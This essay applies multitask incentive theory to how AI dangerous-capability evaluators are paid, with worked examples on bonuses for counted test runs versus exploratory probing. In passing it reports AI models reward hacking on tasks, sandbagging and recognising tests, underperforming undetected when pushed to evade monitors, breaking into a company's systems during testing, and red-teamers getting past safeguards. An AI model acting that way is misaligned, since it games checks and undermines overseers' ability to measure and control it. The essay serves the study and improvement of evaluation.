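# Paying AI evaluators for countable work: the multitask incentive problem

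## What do AI evaluators do, and which parts of it can be counted?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could contribute to serious harm, for instance by helping an amateur develop a biological weapon or by breaking into a well-defended computer network on its own. Developers of the most capable models run these tests before release. Some also bring in outside specialists, such as the non-profits METR and Apollo Research, or give early access to government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute. An evaluator is any person or organisation that runs these tests. The payer is the developer, government body or philanthropic funder that hires the evaluator and sets the terms.

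Hiring an evaluator involves what economists call moral hazard, which arises when a payer (the "principal") cannot observe the effort it is paying for. A developer can see that an evaluator ran 3,000 tests, but not whether anyone thought hard about which tests to run. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, only some of them measurable, and predicted that rewarding the measurable tasks would pull effort away from the others. How far AI testing fits that description depends on what the work consists of and how much of it can be counted.

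### From threat scenario to report

An evaluation of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, for example, begins with a threat scenario that specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and which step the model might supply that they could not manage alone. The evaluator turns the scenario into tasks, often set in a cyber range, a simulated network where the model must find and exploit a series of weaknesses. The evaluator also decides how to score the attempts and what level of success would be concerning. It then needs access to the model, preferably a "helpful-only" version that the developer has trained to answer even harmful requests, because an ordinary model's refusals could hide what it can do.

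The next step is elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full abilities, which takes much of an evaluator's skill. The score depends on the setup as well as the model. To act on a network, a model needs a harness, meaning the prompts, tools, memory and control software around it. OpenAI explains in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) that a harness which saves progress and retries failed actions may let a model finish a long task that the same model never completes in a simpler harness. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget on its cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget.

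In some tests, the evaluator follows a script, running each task a fixed number of times and recording the successes. Red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make a model or its safeguards fail, can also be scripted, for example with a list of known attack prompts. Or it can be exploratory probing, an unscripted search in which each step depends on the result of the last. The UK institute's red-teamers worked this way on the safeguards of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model. They found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on many different requests. That gave them a reason to build a harness, using OpenAI's coding tool Codex, that preserved the pattern through long interactions.

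Subject experts can do similar probing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes asking specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. OpenAI calls this expert probing and reserves the term "red teaming" for stress tests of safeguards. The distinction matters little for pay, because the value of both depends on what the tester thinks of trying.

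Before writing the report, the evaluator has to check that the scores reflect what the model can do. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model is likely to complete, measured by how long a person would need. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the task or the scoring instead of doing the work. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours. Such checks can also find tasks that no model could have solved because a file was missing or the answer key was wrong.

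| Step | What leaves a count | What leaves none |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | Scenarios written, workshops held | Whether the list includes the attack that matters |
| Test design | Tasks built | Whether success on them predicts success outside the test |
| Elicitation | Tokens, attempts, tools supplied | Whether a cleverer setup would have drawn out more |
| Scripted testing | Runs completed, success rate | Very little |
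| Exploratory probing | Hours, logged prompts | The quality of the ideas, and which leads the tester dropped |
| Checking | Transcripts read, runs disqualified | How closely anyone read them |
| Report | Delivery date, required headings | Whether the conclusions go beyond the evidence |

Every step produces some number, but the numbers differ in how closely they track the value of the work. A thousand scripted runs are very nearly what the payer wanted from that step. A tester can spend an hour of probing on small variations on last month's prompts or on a new line of attack, and the timesheet will look the same. Test runs, logged prompts and hours are all counted work, in the sense that a contract can refer to them, but no contract can refer in the same way to the quality of exploratory probing.

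### Why "no danger found" is a poor basis for pay

Payers in many trades avoid moral hazard by paying for results. A salesperson earns commission on sales, so the employer doesn't need to monitor the sales calls. AI evaluation has no comparable result to pay for. A report of "no danger found" may mean that the model is safe or that the search was weak, and the payer can't tell which from the report.

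A payer can learn little from such a report about how carefully the evaluator searched, and the rarer the danger, the less it can learn. Suppose that half of all models have a certain dangerous capability, and that where it exists, a diligent evaluator finds it 80% of the time and a careless one 20% of the time. The diligent evaluator will then report no danger for 60% of models and the careless one for 90%. If the payer initially thought the evaluator was equally likely to be diligent or careless, one clean report should raise its estimate of the chance of carelessness from 50% to 60%. If only one model in twenty has the capability, the rates of clean reports become 96% and 99%, and the estimate rises only to about 51%.

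Later events seldom show whether an evaluation was right. A missed capability may go unused, or safeguards may stop the people who try to use it. An attacker may also succeed without anyone tracing the help back to the model. If harm is discovered, it may be long after the evaluator has been paid and the developer has replaced the model.

More testing reduces the doubt but doesn't remove it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that the worst behaviour an evaluation uncovers is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Similarly, OpenAI's playbook recommends that evaluators present a score as a lower bound when performance is still improving at the largest budget.

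A model may also sandbag, which means underperforming on purpose when its output suggests that it has recognised a test. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead the developer to block its release. The model still answered correctly, but its written reasoning showed signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of the samples, compared with none in the comparison condition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a later model, reports that the model could underperform without detection when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI also cautions in the document that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

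Closer supervision would help the payer judge how well an evaluator searched, but a developer that pays for tests of its own model has good reasons not to watch. If it sees the test questions, it can train on them, even by accident, and spoil the next evaluation. Brundage and colleagues therefore want developers to commit not to view, retain or train on a test's inputs and outputs without the evaluator's consent. OpenAI offers outside testers an arrangement under which it keeps no record of their sessions, where technically feasible. This protection is sensible, but it worsens the moral hazard because the developer gives up the only record an expert might have used to judge the search.

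### Quantities in the European rules

Rules for evaluation therefore mostly specify resources and procedures. The fullest example is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), describes it as a voluntary tool, prepared by independent experts, that developers can use to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

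In that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, Appendix 3 sets requirements for model evaluations. Under Appendix 3.4, developers must give evaluation teams enough time to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most risks and methods. The neighbouring requirements have no such figure. Staffing, engineering support and compute budgets must be "adequate", which for compute includes room for long runs, parallel runs and repeats. Appendix 3.1 requires reproducibility, along with internal and external validity (roughly, that a test supports its own conclusion and that the conclusion holds outside the test). Appendix 3.2 requires elicitation to match at least what the relevant misuse actors could manage.

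The 20-day rule requires the developer to leave time for the work. It doesn't measure what an evaluator produces, and nobody's pay depends on it. It is still likely to influence what developers prioritize, because an inspector can check 20 days against a calendar, whereas deciding whether elicitation was state of the art takes another expert and much argument. A developer in a hurry therefore has reason to prioritize the 20 days. The Code also lets the developer rely on an outside evaluator's own assurance that its staffing is adequate, so one of the inputs closest to effort is self-certified.

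Elicitation is also pulled towards what is easy to record. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) lists the practices of eight developers alongside Appendix 3.2. The entries include flexible token limits and "pass@5" results, in which a model gets credit for a question if any of five attempts succeeds. These details are useful, but they don't show whether the people who designed the setup had tried the approach that would have worked.

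Twenty business days would also have been generous by the standards of the time. *Indicator Survey Responses 02*, published by the Future of Life Institute in July 2025, contains three developers' answers about outside testing. The longest continuous access OpenAI had given any outside evaluator was in the band "more than two weeks", and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI answered "more than three weeks". xAI had commissioned no outside tests before release. Brundage and colleagues found that evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks for an assessment and often get only days.

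Even a count of days can mislead. miclchen warns in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* that access seven days before launch does not imply seven days of evaluation, and that the version testers receive may differ meaningfully from the one the public gets.

### What the EU is buying

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, also pays evaluators. Its tender for technical assistance on AI safety was worth €9,080,000, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of the six lots cover particular risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks. The sixth is for software, cloud support and methods for testing models that act as agents.

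The tender notice from the European Commission's AI Office, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, lists the services that the five risk lots share. Contractors organise workshops that produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds. They develop new evaluation tools for the Commission's private use and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They write a reference procedure and a reporting template, and they brief the AI Office regularly on new models, incidents and elicitation techniques. They also carry out "complex evaluations" on demand, including red-teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a task with a model's help than without it.

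Most of these are deliverables that an official can easily confirm, such as a workshop, a template or a scheduled briefing. The open-ended searching falls under the on-demand item, which is a reasonable way to buy work whose volume the buyer cannot foresee. It also means that the contractor's firm obligations are mostly the ones that are easy to confirm, while the amount of searching depends on what the AI Office later requests. The notice gives no unit prices for these services, so it shows what the Commission wants delivered but not whether anyone earns more by running more tests.

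The winners include established evaluators. The research organisation FAR.AI announced in *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* that it would supply threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models under the first lot. SecureBio (2026), a member of the same consortium, called the award its second major government contract for biological evaluations, after one from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The terms for evaluators that developers hire are less settled. In June 2026 the AI Office was still inviting experts to a workshop on what independence and qualifications these evaluators should have (European Commission, *Call for participants*, 2026).

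### Reported counts and undisclosed pay

Developers sometimes publish the volume of their testing in system cards, the safety documents that they release with new models. VentureBeat reports that OpenAI's 2025 card for GPT-5 described more than 5,000 hours of red-teaming by over 400 external testers, or roughly a dozen hours each. The total shows the scale of the testing but not how the testers spent their time. If they all rediscovered the same few weaknesses, they could log as many hours as if they had each tested different areas.

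Hours are one of several units that evaluators can count. The GPT-6 Astra card of September 2026 mentions a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports resistance to attack as a function of the attacker's budget. With a budget of *n* attempts, the model passes only if it withstands all *n*, so readers can see how safety declines as the attacker keeps trying. OpenAI's playbook recommends, for the same purpose, that evaluators disclose turns, tokens, retries, elapsed time and cost. A result is hard to interpret without its budget, and more reporting of counts would be welcome for that reason alone.

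It is harder to say how often developers report human testing hours. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards vary substantially in how they describe outside testing, often omit details of method, and sometimes do not name the evaluators. The GPT-5 figure is one documented case, and we can't assume from it that developers usually report hours.

Pay is even less clear. In its 2025 account of external testing, OpenAI says that it offers compensation to all its third-party assessors and that some decline it. It says it compensates them with direct payment, credits towards the cost of using the models, or both, and that none of this depends on the results. Credits cover only queries, so an evaluator that receives nothing else has to find money for staff time elsewhere. A few months earlier, OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute only that it paid private consultants "in some instances".

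None of these statements gives a unit of pay. OpenAI does not disclose whether it pays testers by the hour, by the task or with a fixed fee. The contract excerpts it published class the terms of the agreement as confidential, which may explain why others do not disclose this either. Hourly pay for an individual red-teamer would be unremarkable, and it would clearly be pay for counted work, but outsiders cannot tell from these disclosures how common it is.

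More is known about where evaluators' money comes from. Brundage and colleagues report that assessment organisations are funded by philanthropy and payments from developers. Government institutes have public budgets, and the UK AI Security Institute's is £66 million a year. A grant or public budget need not depend on the number of tests, but a funder that counts outputs when deciding whether to renew a grant would link the two. OpenAI runs a Safety Bug Bounty, which rewards outsiders for reporting certain failures. Failures in which hostile text hijacks a user's AI agent must be reproducible at least half the time to qualify. The bounty pays for findings and is separate from the commissioned assessments covered by OpenAI's rule about results.

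### Checkbox auditing and the question of who pays

Brundage and colleagues come closest to stating the danger of counted work in AI testing. They propose audits that are broader than capability evaluations, in which independent experts with access to confidential information verify a developer's claims about safety and security and examine its practices as a whole. They list keeping such audits from becoming a "checkbox exercise" among the most urgent challenges. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that once a metric becomes a target, people optimise the metric and neglect what it stood for. Their precedent is financial auditing, where the US body that inspects auditors of public companies has repeatedly raised concerns about box-checking that risks missing systemic problems.

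They argue that standards that are too rigid lead to box-ticking, while standards that are too loose let developers shop for a friendly opinion and let auditors cut corners. They propose a standard process and reproducible methods, with freedom for auditors to choose their own tests and change the scope as they learn. They also insist that flexible, minimally structured red-teaming remains essential for finding failures that structured approaches might miss. Their warning is a judgement drawn mainly from other industries, and it doesn't show that AI evaluators have already shifted their effort towards work that can be counted.

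Their chief concern about payment is independence. They say pay should not depend on an audit's results, but they think even that rule is not enough, because an auditor may still expect future work or continued access to depend on pleasing the client. They list other possible sources of money, including insurers, pools run by a regulator, industry-wide levies and business customers in high-stakes sectors. They think insurers and regulators deserve particular attention, since an insurer loses money when it misjudges a risk. They recommend no single model because evidence is lacking, but they call for urgent research and for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026.

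Changing who pays would ease the pressure to reach a favourable verdict, but an insurer or a regulator would be no better able to see how hard the evaluator had searched. Once the parties agree, for good reason, that pay must not depend on the verdict, the payer's simple options are a fixed sum or one that varies with the hours, prompts and test runs it can count.

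## How does a bonus for counted work change what evaluators do?

If a payer adds a bonus for test runs, evaluators will do more of them. They will do less exploratory probing if the runs use up the time and access that probing needs, and more if the runs make probing easier.

### The schoolteacher problem

The theory behind this claim began as an attempt to explain fixed wages. Economists had mostly studied workers with a single task. In those models, the employer ties pay to output, and the main reason to tie it less closely is that output depends partly on luck and workers dislike risk. Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, pointed out that these models don't explain why employers often pay a fixed wage even when they have good, objective measures of output. They proposed that employers do this because workers have other tasks too.

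Holmström and Milgrom's leading example was a dispute over whether to pay schoolteachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents preferred a fixed wage because they expected teachers paid by test scores to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and spoken and written communication. Holmström and Milgrom also mention a teacher in South Carolina who gave her students the answers to a state test, but their argument doesn't depend on cheating or on an inaccurate test. Even if a test measured basic skills perfectly, paying teachers by its scores could still draw them away from everything else.

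For an AI evaluator, scripted runs are like the basic skills, and exploratory probing is like the creative thinking. The payer wants both but can count only the runs.

### The set-up

The evaluator chooses how much effort to put into counted runs, t₁, and into probing, t₂. The letter t alone stands for the pair. The benefit to the payer, B(t), is the value of what the evaluation reveals about the AI model. The evaluator's private cost, C(t), is the monetary value of fatigue, boredom and other work given up. It can be negative, since people may enjoy some of their work.

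The payer observes neither effort directly, only a signal x = t₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with mean zero and variance σ². In AI testing, the noise could come from limits on access to the model, so two evaluators who work equally hard could finish different numbers of runs. Testers told Axios that they often share a single connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage caps (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

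An evaluator's pay is αx + β, where x is the number of units of counted work, α is the bonus rate per unit, and β is a fixed sum. With flat pay, α is zero, so the evaluator receives β whatever the count.

An evaluator that dislikes risk will value uncertain pay at less than its average. Holmström and Milgrom express this as a "certainty equivalent", the guaranteed sum that the evaluator would consider just as good as the whole arrangement:

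αt₁ + β − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The first two terms are expected pay, the third is the cost of the work, and the last is the risk premium, where r measures how much the evaluator dislikes risk. Multiplying the noise by α multiplies its variance by α², so doubling the bonus rate quadruples the risk premium. If r is 0.5 and σ² is 4, the premium is 2.25 at a bonus rate of 1.5 and 9 at a bonus rate of 3. The payer bears the premium because it has to offer enough for the evaluator to accept the job.

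The payer receives B(t) and expects to pay αt₁ + β. Adding the two sides together gives their joint gain:

B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

Pay cancels out of the joint gain, because every dollar the payer spends is a dollar the evaluator receives. The bonus rate still affects the joint gain through the risk premium and the evaluator's effort. The fixed part of pay, β, affects neither and only divides the gain between the two sides. An evaluator with many other offers can negotiate a larger β, but in this theory it will spend its time the same way as one with a smaller β.

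### Why pay in a straight line?

Real contracts can include steps, such as a lump sum for reaching 1,000 runs, and people can game them. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) describes a salesperson who is far from the monthly target as the month ends and so delays sales to get a head start on next month's target. A salesperson who has already met the target may do the same. A linear scheme removes this temptation because each sale earns the same amount, regardless of how many came before it.

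Holmström and Milgrom (1987), in *Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives*, had already turned this intuition into a theorem. They studied a worker who adjusts effort over time and whose attitude to risk doesn't change with wealth, and found that the best pay scheme is linear, partly because the worker has many opportunities to exploit a more complicated one. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, also arrived at linear pay, but by assuming that the payer knows only some of the actions open to the worker and judges each contract by its worst case.

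The 1991 paper describes its model as best suited to pay over a short period, such as a month or a quarter. Outside evaluations of AI models are usually even shorter, and an evaluator may care more about the next contract than about any bonus in this one. Holmström argues that the same problems arise when workers try to impress whoever decides their future. If a funder counts test runs when deciding whether to renew a grant, α can stand for how much one more run improves the evaluator's prospects, even if the grant is a fixed sum.

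### The evaluator's response

The evaluator chooses t₁ and t₂ to maximize its certainty equivalent. Neither β nor the risk premium depends on t₁ or t₂, so this is the same as maximizing αt₁ − C(t), the expected bonus minus the cost of the work.

Write C₁ for the marginal cost of runs, meaning the cost of a little more effort on them, and C₂ for the marginal cost of probing. The evaluator will add runs as long as the bonus for the next unit exceeds its cost, and will stop when the two are equal. Probing earns no bonus, so the evaluator will continue only until a little more of it would start to be a burden. If it does some of both, its choice satisfies two conditions:

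C₁ = α and C₂ = 0

The payer's benefit, B, appears in neither condition. An evaluator may care about finding dangers, but that concern enters through C, by making the work less burdensome.

A numerical example shows what happens when α rises. Suppose that

B = 2t₁ + 6t₂

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 3t₁ − 3t₂

A unit of probing is worth three times as much to the payer as a unit of runs. The squared terms in C make each task more tiring as the evaluator does more of it. The term ½t₁t₂ makes each task more tiring as the evaluator does more of the other. The last two terms represent baseline motivation, the interest and professional pride that lead an evaluator to do some of each task without a bonus.

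The marginal costs are C₁ = t₁ + ½t₂ − 3 and C₂ = t₂ + ½t₁ − 3. Setting C₂ to zero gives t₂ = 3 − ½t₁, so each extra unit of runs displaces half a unit of probing. Substituting this into C₁ = α gives t₁ = 2 + (4/3)α and t₂ = 2 − (2/3)α. Both formulas hold until probing reaches zero.

| Bonus rate α | Runs t₁ | Probing t₂ | Benefit B | Evaluator's cost C | B − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 16 | −6 | 22 |
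| 1.5 | 4 | 1 | 14 | −4.5 | 18.5 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 |

As the bonus rate rises from 0 to 3, the count triples while the value of the evaluation falls by a quarter. Suppose one unit of t₁ produces 500 runs and one unit of money is $10,000. A bonus rate of 3 is then $60 a run, which raises the expected number of runs from 1,000 to 3,000 and lowers the value of the evaluation from $160,000 to $120,000. A payer that looked only at the number of runs would think the bonus had worked very well.

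The payer also has to pay more for the less valuable evaluation. With flat pay, the evaluator enjoys the work on balance, so its cost is −6. At a bonus rate of 3, it does so many runs that the enjoyment is gone and its cost rises to zero. It earns 18 in bonuses, so the payer can cut the fixed sum by 12 and leave the evaluator as well off as before. Total pay still rises by 6 while the benefit falls by 4, which leaves the payer 10 worse off. This loss equals the fall in B − C from 22 to 12, and any risk premium would add to it.

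These losses depend on how much probing the evaluator would do without a bonus, because a bonus can only crowd out probing that would otherwise have happened. If we delete the last two terms of C, an evaluator on flat pay does no work. A bonus rate of 1.5 then produces 1.5 units of runs, no probing and a benefit of 3, which is better than nothing. Holmström and Milgrom note that one can usually ignore what people would do without a bonus in single-task theories, but that it can matter a lot when there are several tasks.

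The extra runs that the bonus encourages make probing take more effort, but the evaluator remains just as curious, because the baseline terms stay at 3 whatever the bonus rate. This differs from psychologists' worry that payment may reduce people's interest in the work itself.

### When a bonus crowds probing out, and when it draws it in

The term ½t₁t₂ causes the problem. Economists describe its effect with the cross term C₁₂, the amount by which one more unit of runs raises the marginal cost of probing, which is ½ in the example. The tasks are substitutes when C₁₂ is positive and complements when it is negative. With substitutes, more effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly, which is called effort substitution.

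For any smooth cost function, as long as the evaluator is doing some of both tasks, the effect of the bonus rate on probing is

dt₂/dα = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more costly as the evaluator does more of it. The theory assumes that costs rise at an increasing rate, which makes the denominator positive, so the direction of the effect depends only on the sign of C₁₂. In the example, the fraction is −½ divided by ¾, or −2/3, as before.

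The next table varies C₁₂ and keeps B fixed. It also sets the baseline terms to 3, 2 and 1 in turn, so that the evaluator always starts from efforts of (2, 2) and a benefit of 16 under flat pay.

| Cross term C₁₂ | Runs t₁ at α = 3 | Probing t₂ at α = 3 | Benefit B at α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ (substitutes) | 6 | 0 | 12 |
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 2 | 22 |
| −½ (complements) | 6 | 4 | 36 |

When runs and probing are complements, the same bonus that ended probing in the first case doubles it. Evaluators do 6 runs in both cases, so the payer could not tell the cases apart from the number of runs.

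A bonus for runs may benefit the payer even when runs and probing are substitutes. If a unit of runs is worth 2, a unit of probing is worth 6, and C₁₂ is ½, each extra unit of runs displaces half a unit of probing, so the payer gains 2 and loses 3. If C₁₂ is ¼ instead, the payer loses only 1.5 and is better off, although the evaluator probes less. The payer breaks even when C₁₂ is ⅓. Anyone who objects to a bonus because it reduces probing therefore has to show both that the runs displace probing and that the lost probing is worth more than the extra runs.

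A bonus on runs encourages probing only if doing runs makes probing easier or more interesting for the evaluator, that is, if the two tasks are complements in the evaluator's costs. It isn't enough for them to be complements in the payer's benefit, B. A payer might find a good probe more informative when it has many routine results to compare it with, but that alone gives the evaluator no reason to probe more, because the evaluator doesn't receive B.

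### When everything draws on the same attention

Holmström and Milgrom focus mostly on an extreme case in which the evaluator's cost depends only on its total effort, t₁ + t₂, so it doesn't mind how that effort is divided between the two tasks. They still assume that it is happy to work up to some limit without a bonus.

Suppose that limit is 4 units. On flat pay the evaluator will accept any division of the 4 units, so the payer can ask for 2 units each of runs and probing and receive a benefit of 16. Then suppose the payer adds a bonus of 0.01 per unit of runs. Moving a unit of effort from probing to runs is no harder for the evaluator and earns it 0.01, so it stops probing altogether. It ends up doing slightly more than 4 units of runs, and the benefit falls to about 8.

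Any positive bonus ends probing. The two conditions from before cannot both hold, because the tasks now have the same marginal cost, which cannot equal both α and zero. A larger bonus will buy more runs but won't bring the probing back. Holmström and Milgrom use this case to show that flat pay can be best even when the payer can measure one of the tasks well.

I would not expect a real evaluator to abandon probing for a cent.

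People tire of repetitive work and like variety, so each task becomes harder to continue the more of it they do. Holmström and Milgrom call their assumption a simplification because it makes all tasks equally good substitutes and rules out complements. The closer an evaluator's tasks are to being equally good substitutes, though, the smaller the bonus needed to do serious harm.

### What competes with probing, and what helps it

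The two tasks compete most obviously for time, since outside evaluators often have only days with a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that longer access lets evaluators design tests for the particular model, then adapt, debug and repeat them. Under a short deadline, an evaluator can still run an existing test suite but may not have time to develop a new one.

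Apollo Research received its first version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before release. According to the system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected the experiments it needed to take a significant amount of time to develop, and decided not to give a formal assessment. The UK AI Security Institute had three working days with the same model. Nothing in this account suggests that either evaluator had a bonus for runs, but with so little time, such a bonus would have made it expensive to spend a day on an idea that might fail.

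Access to the model can be an even tighter limit than time, because working late doesn't raise a usage cap. The testers who spoke to Axios said caps prevented them from running large or thorough evaluations in the time available. Under a cap, each scripted attempt uses queries that a tester could have used for probing, even if software does all the work.

It is less clear whether test runs compete with probing for evaluators' concentration. Software can run a test suite overnight, and if the suite has its own allowance of queries, it may hardly take anything away from probing. But people still have to set up the runs, fix the ones that break and read the transcripts. An evaluator with a bonus for runs could save attention by skipping the reading, which would also make the count less useful.

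Some of these limits are easing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo has since taken steps towards working inside developers, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive access like that of an employee. Earlier and deeper access should make runs and probing compete less for days and queries. It will not increase the number of skilled testers, so the two tasks will probably still compete for their hours.

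Routine runs may also help with probing, because a strange result can give a tester a place to start, and finding one is often the hardest part of an open-ended search. During safety testing in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios took this as evidence that some of the most dangerous behaviour can emerge in testing before release.

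Anthropic used routine transcripts in this way when it checked Claude Opus 4.6 for sandbagging. According to the system card passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, Anthropic took a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous capability evaluations of several versions of the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each one for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or anything else unusual, and a researcher reviewed those that scored above a set threshold. The researchers found no explicit sandbagging by Opus 4.6, but they learned which transcripts deserved a closer look, and they could not have used this method without many routine runs.

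None of these accounts measures C₁₂, and it probably changes as the runs accumulate. The first few hundred runs may make probing easier by showing the evaluator where a model behaves oddly, but the next ten thousand may repeat the same information and use up the remaining queries. A bonus that pays the same for every run gives the evaluator no reason to stop after the first few hundred.

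## When is flat pay the better choice?

A payer that can predict how an evaluator will respond to a bonus can work out the best bonus to offer. That bonus depends mainly on how much probing the extra runs displace and how valuable that probing was, and much less on how accurately the payer can count the runs.

### The best bonus rate

The best rate maximizes the joint gain, B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ², given that the evaluator chooses its own efforts. B₁ is the value to the payer of one more unit of runs, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of probing.

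Suppose the payer raises the bonus rate just enough to get a little more effort on runs. Per unit of extra runs, the payer gains B₁. The evaluator bears a cost of α, its marginal cost of runs. The runs also displace C₁₂/C₂₂ units of probing, each worth B₂ to the payer. Giving up that probing saves the evaluator nothing, because its marginal cost of probing is zero. Leaving risk aside, the joint gain therefore changes by

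B₁ − α − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂

To get each extra unit of runs, the payer has to raise α by C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂, which is ¾ in the running example. A higher α also makes the evaluator's pay riskier, and the risk premium grows by rσ²α for each unit added to α. At the best rate, the gain from more runs just covers the extra premium:

B₁ − α − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ = rσ²α(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

Solving for α gives

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

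Holmström and Milgrom reach the same result from a general formula for any number of tasks. They let the noise in one task's measure become infinite, which represents a task that nobody can measure. The formula applies as long as the evaluator does some of both tasks.

The denominator is always positive, so whether the payer should offer a bonus depends only on the numerator. When runs and probing are substitutes, the payer should offer no bonus if B₁ is at most B₂C₁₂/C₂₂, which means a unit of runs is worth no more than the probing it displaces.

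In the running example, B₁ is 2, B₂ is 6 and C₁₂ is ½. Suppose that rσ², which combines the evaluator's dislike of risk with the noise in the count, is 1. The numerator is then 2 − 3 = −1 and the denominator is 1.75, so the best rate is −0.57. If a unit of money is $10,000 and a unit of runs is 500 tests, the payer would charge the evaluator about $11 for every test. The evaluator could avoid the charge by leaving runs unlogged. Holmström and Milgrom use this possibility to explain how zero can be the best rate for a desirable task, even when the payer can measure it perfectly reliably.

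Flat pay is still better than a bonus here, even if the count is perfect. Noise appears only in the formula's denominator, so it moves the best bonus rate closer to zero without changing its sign. Without noise, the best rate is −1 instead of −0.57, so the payer has, if anything, a stronger reason not to reward the count.

The joint gain in the example is 22 with flat pay, 17.4 with a bonus rate of 1.5, and 7.5 with a rate of 3. The risk premium accounts for 1.1 of the loss at the lower rate and 4.5 at the higher one. The rest of the loss comes from the change in what the evaluator does.

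Other assumptions about the value of probing and the cross term give different answers. The last row of the next table uses baseline terms of 1 instead of 3 so that the evaluator still starts with two units of each task.

| Value of a unit of probing | Cross term C₁₂ | Best bonus rate | Joint gain with flat pay | Joint gain at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | ½ (substitutes) | 0 (formula: −0.57) | 22 | 22 |
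| 4 | ½ (substitutes) | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 2 | ½ (substitutes) | 0.57 | 14 | 14.4 |
| 6 | −½ (complements) | 2.86 | 18 | 27.5 |

The payer breaks even when a unit of probing is worth 4, twice as much as a unit of runs. If probing is worth only 2, a bonus raises the joint gain, but by less than 3%. If the payer offered this bonus and probing was really worth 6, it would lose 1.1, three times what it had hoped to gain. Choosing flat pay when the tasks are complements loses much more, 9.5. A payer should therefore try to find out whether runs help or hinder probing before estimating the exact value of either.

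### The home contractor

Holmström and Milgrom noticed that contracts for home remodelling seldom reward builders for finishing on time, although delays are common and can badly disrupt a household. Commercial construction contracts often do, so such a clause can be written. Their explanation is that homeowners also want courtesy, attention to detail and helpful advice, which can't be measured for a contract. Commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and monitor its quality, and can then pay for speed without sacrificing quality. They also mention a simpler explanation, that homeowners often change the design during the work, which would nullify a deadline.

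By their Proposition 1, the best contract for the home builder is a fixed fee with no bonus. Let t₁ be the builder's effort on punctuality, which the owner can measure, and t₂ the effort on care, which the owner can't. Let T be the total effort the builder would be happy to supply for a fixed fee. The proof compares three kinds of contract.

With flat pay, the builder supplies T and doesn't mind how it is divided, so the owner can ask for the most valuable division. The owner also pays no risk premium.

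With any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts all effort into punctuality and none into care. Holmström and Milgrom assume that a job done without care is worth nothing, so the benefit falls to zero. The builder's own cost can't fall, because T was the most comfortable amount of work. The joint gain therefore falls by at least the full value of the job.

If the owner penalizes the builder for finishing on time, the builder ignores the schedule completely. The owner could ask for the same division of effort under flat pay without exposing the builder to any risk, so the penalty can't be an improvement.

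This argument holds even if punctuality is measured exactly and the builder doesn't mind risk. An AI developer could apply it directly, with test runs in place of punctuality and exploratory probing in place of care, but only if three strong assumptions hold.

The proof requires the unmeasured task to be indispensable. This assumption seems too strong for AI evaluation, because scripted tests alone can show that a new model is better at cyberattacks than the last one. In the running example, an evaluation with no probing is still worth 12. If runs are valuable enough on their own, a payer may do best to offer a large bonus and give up on probing.

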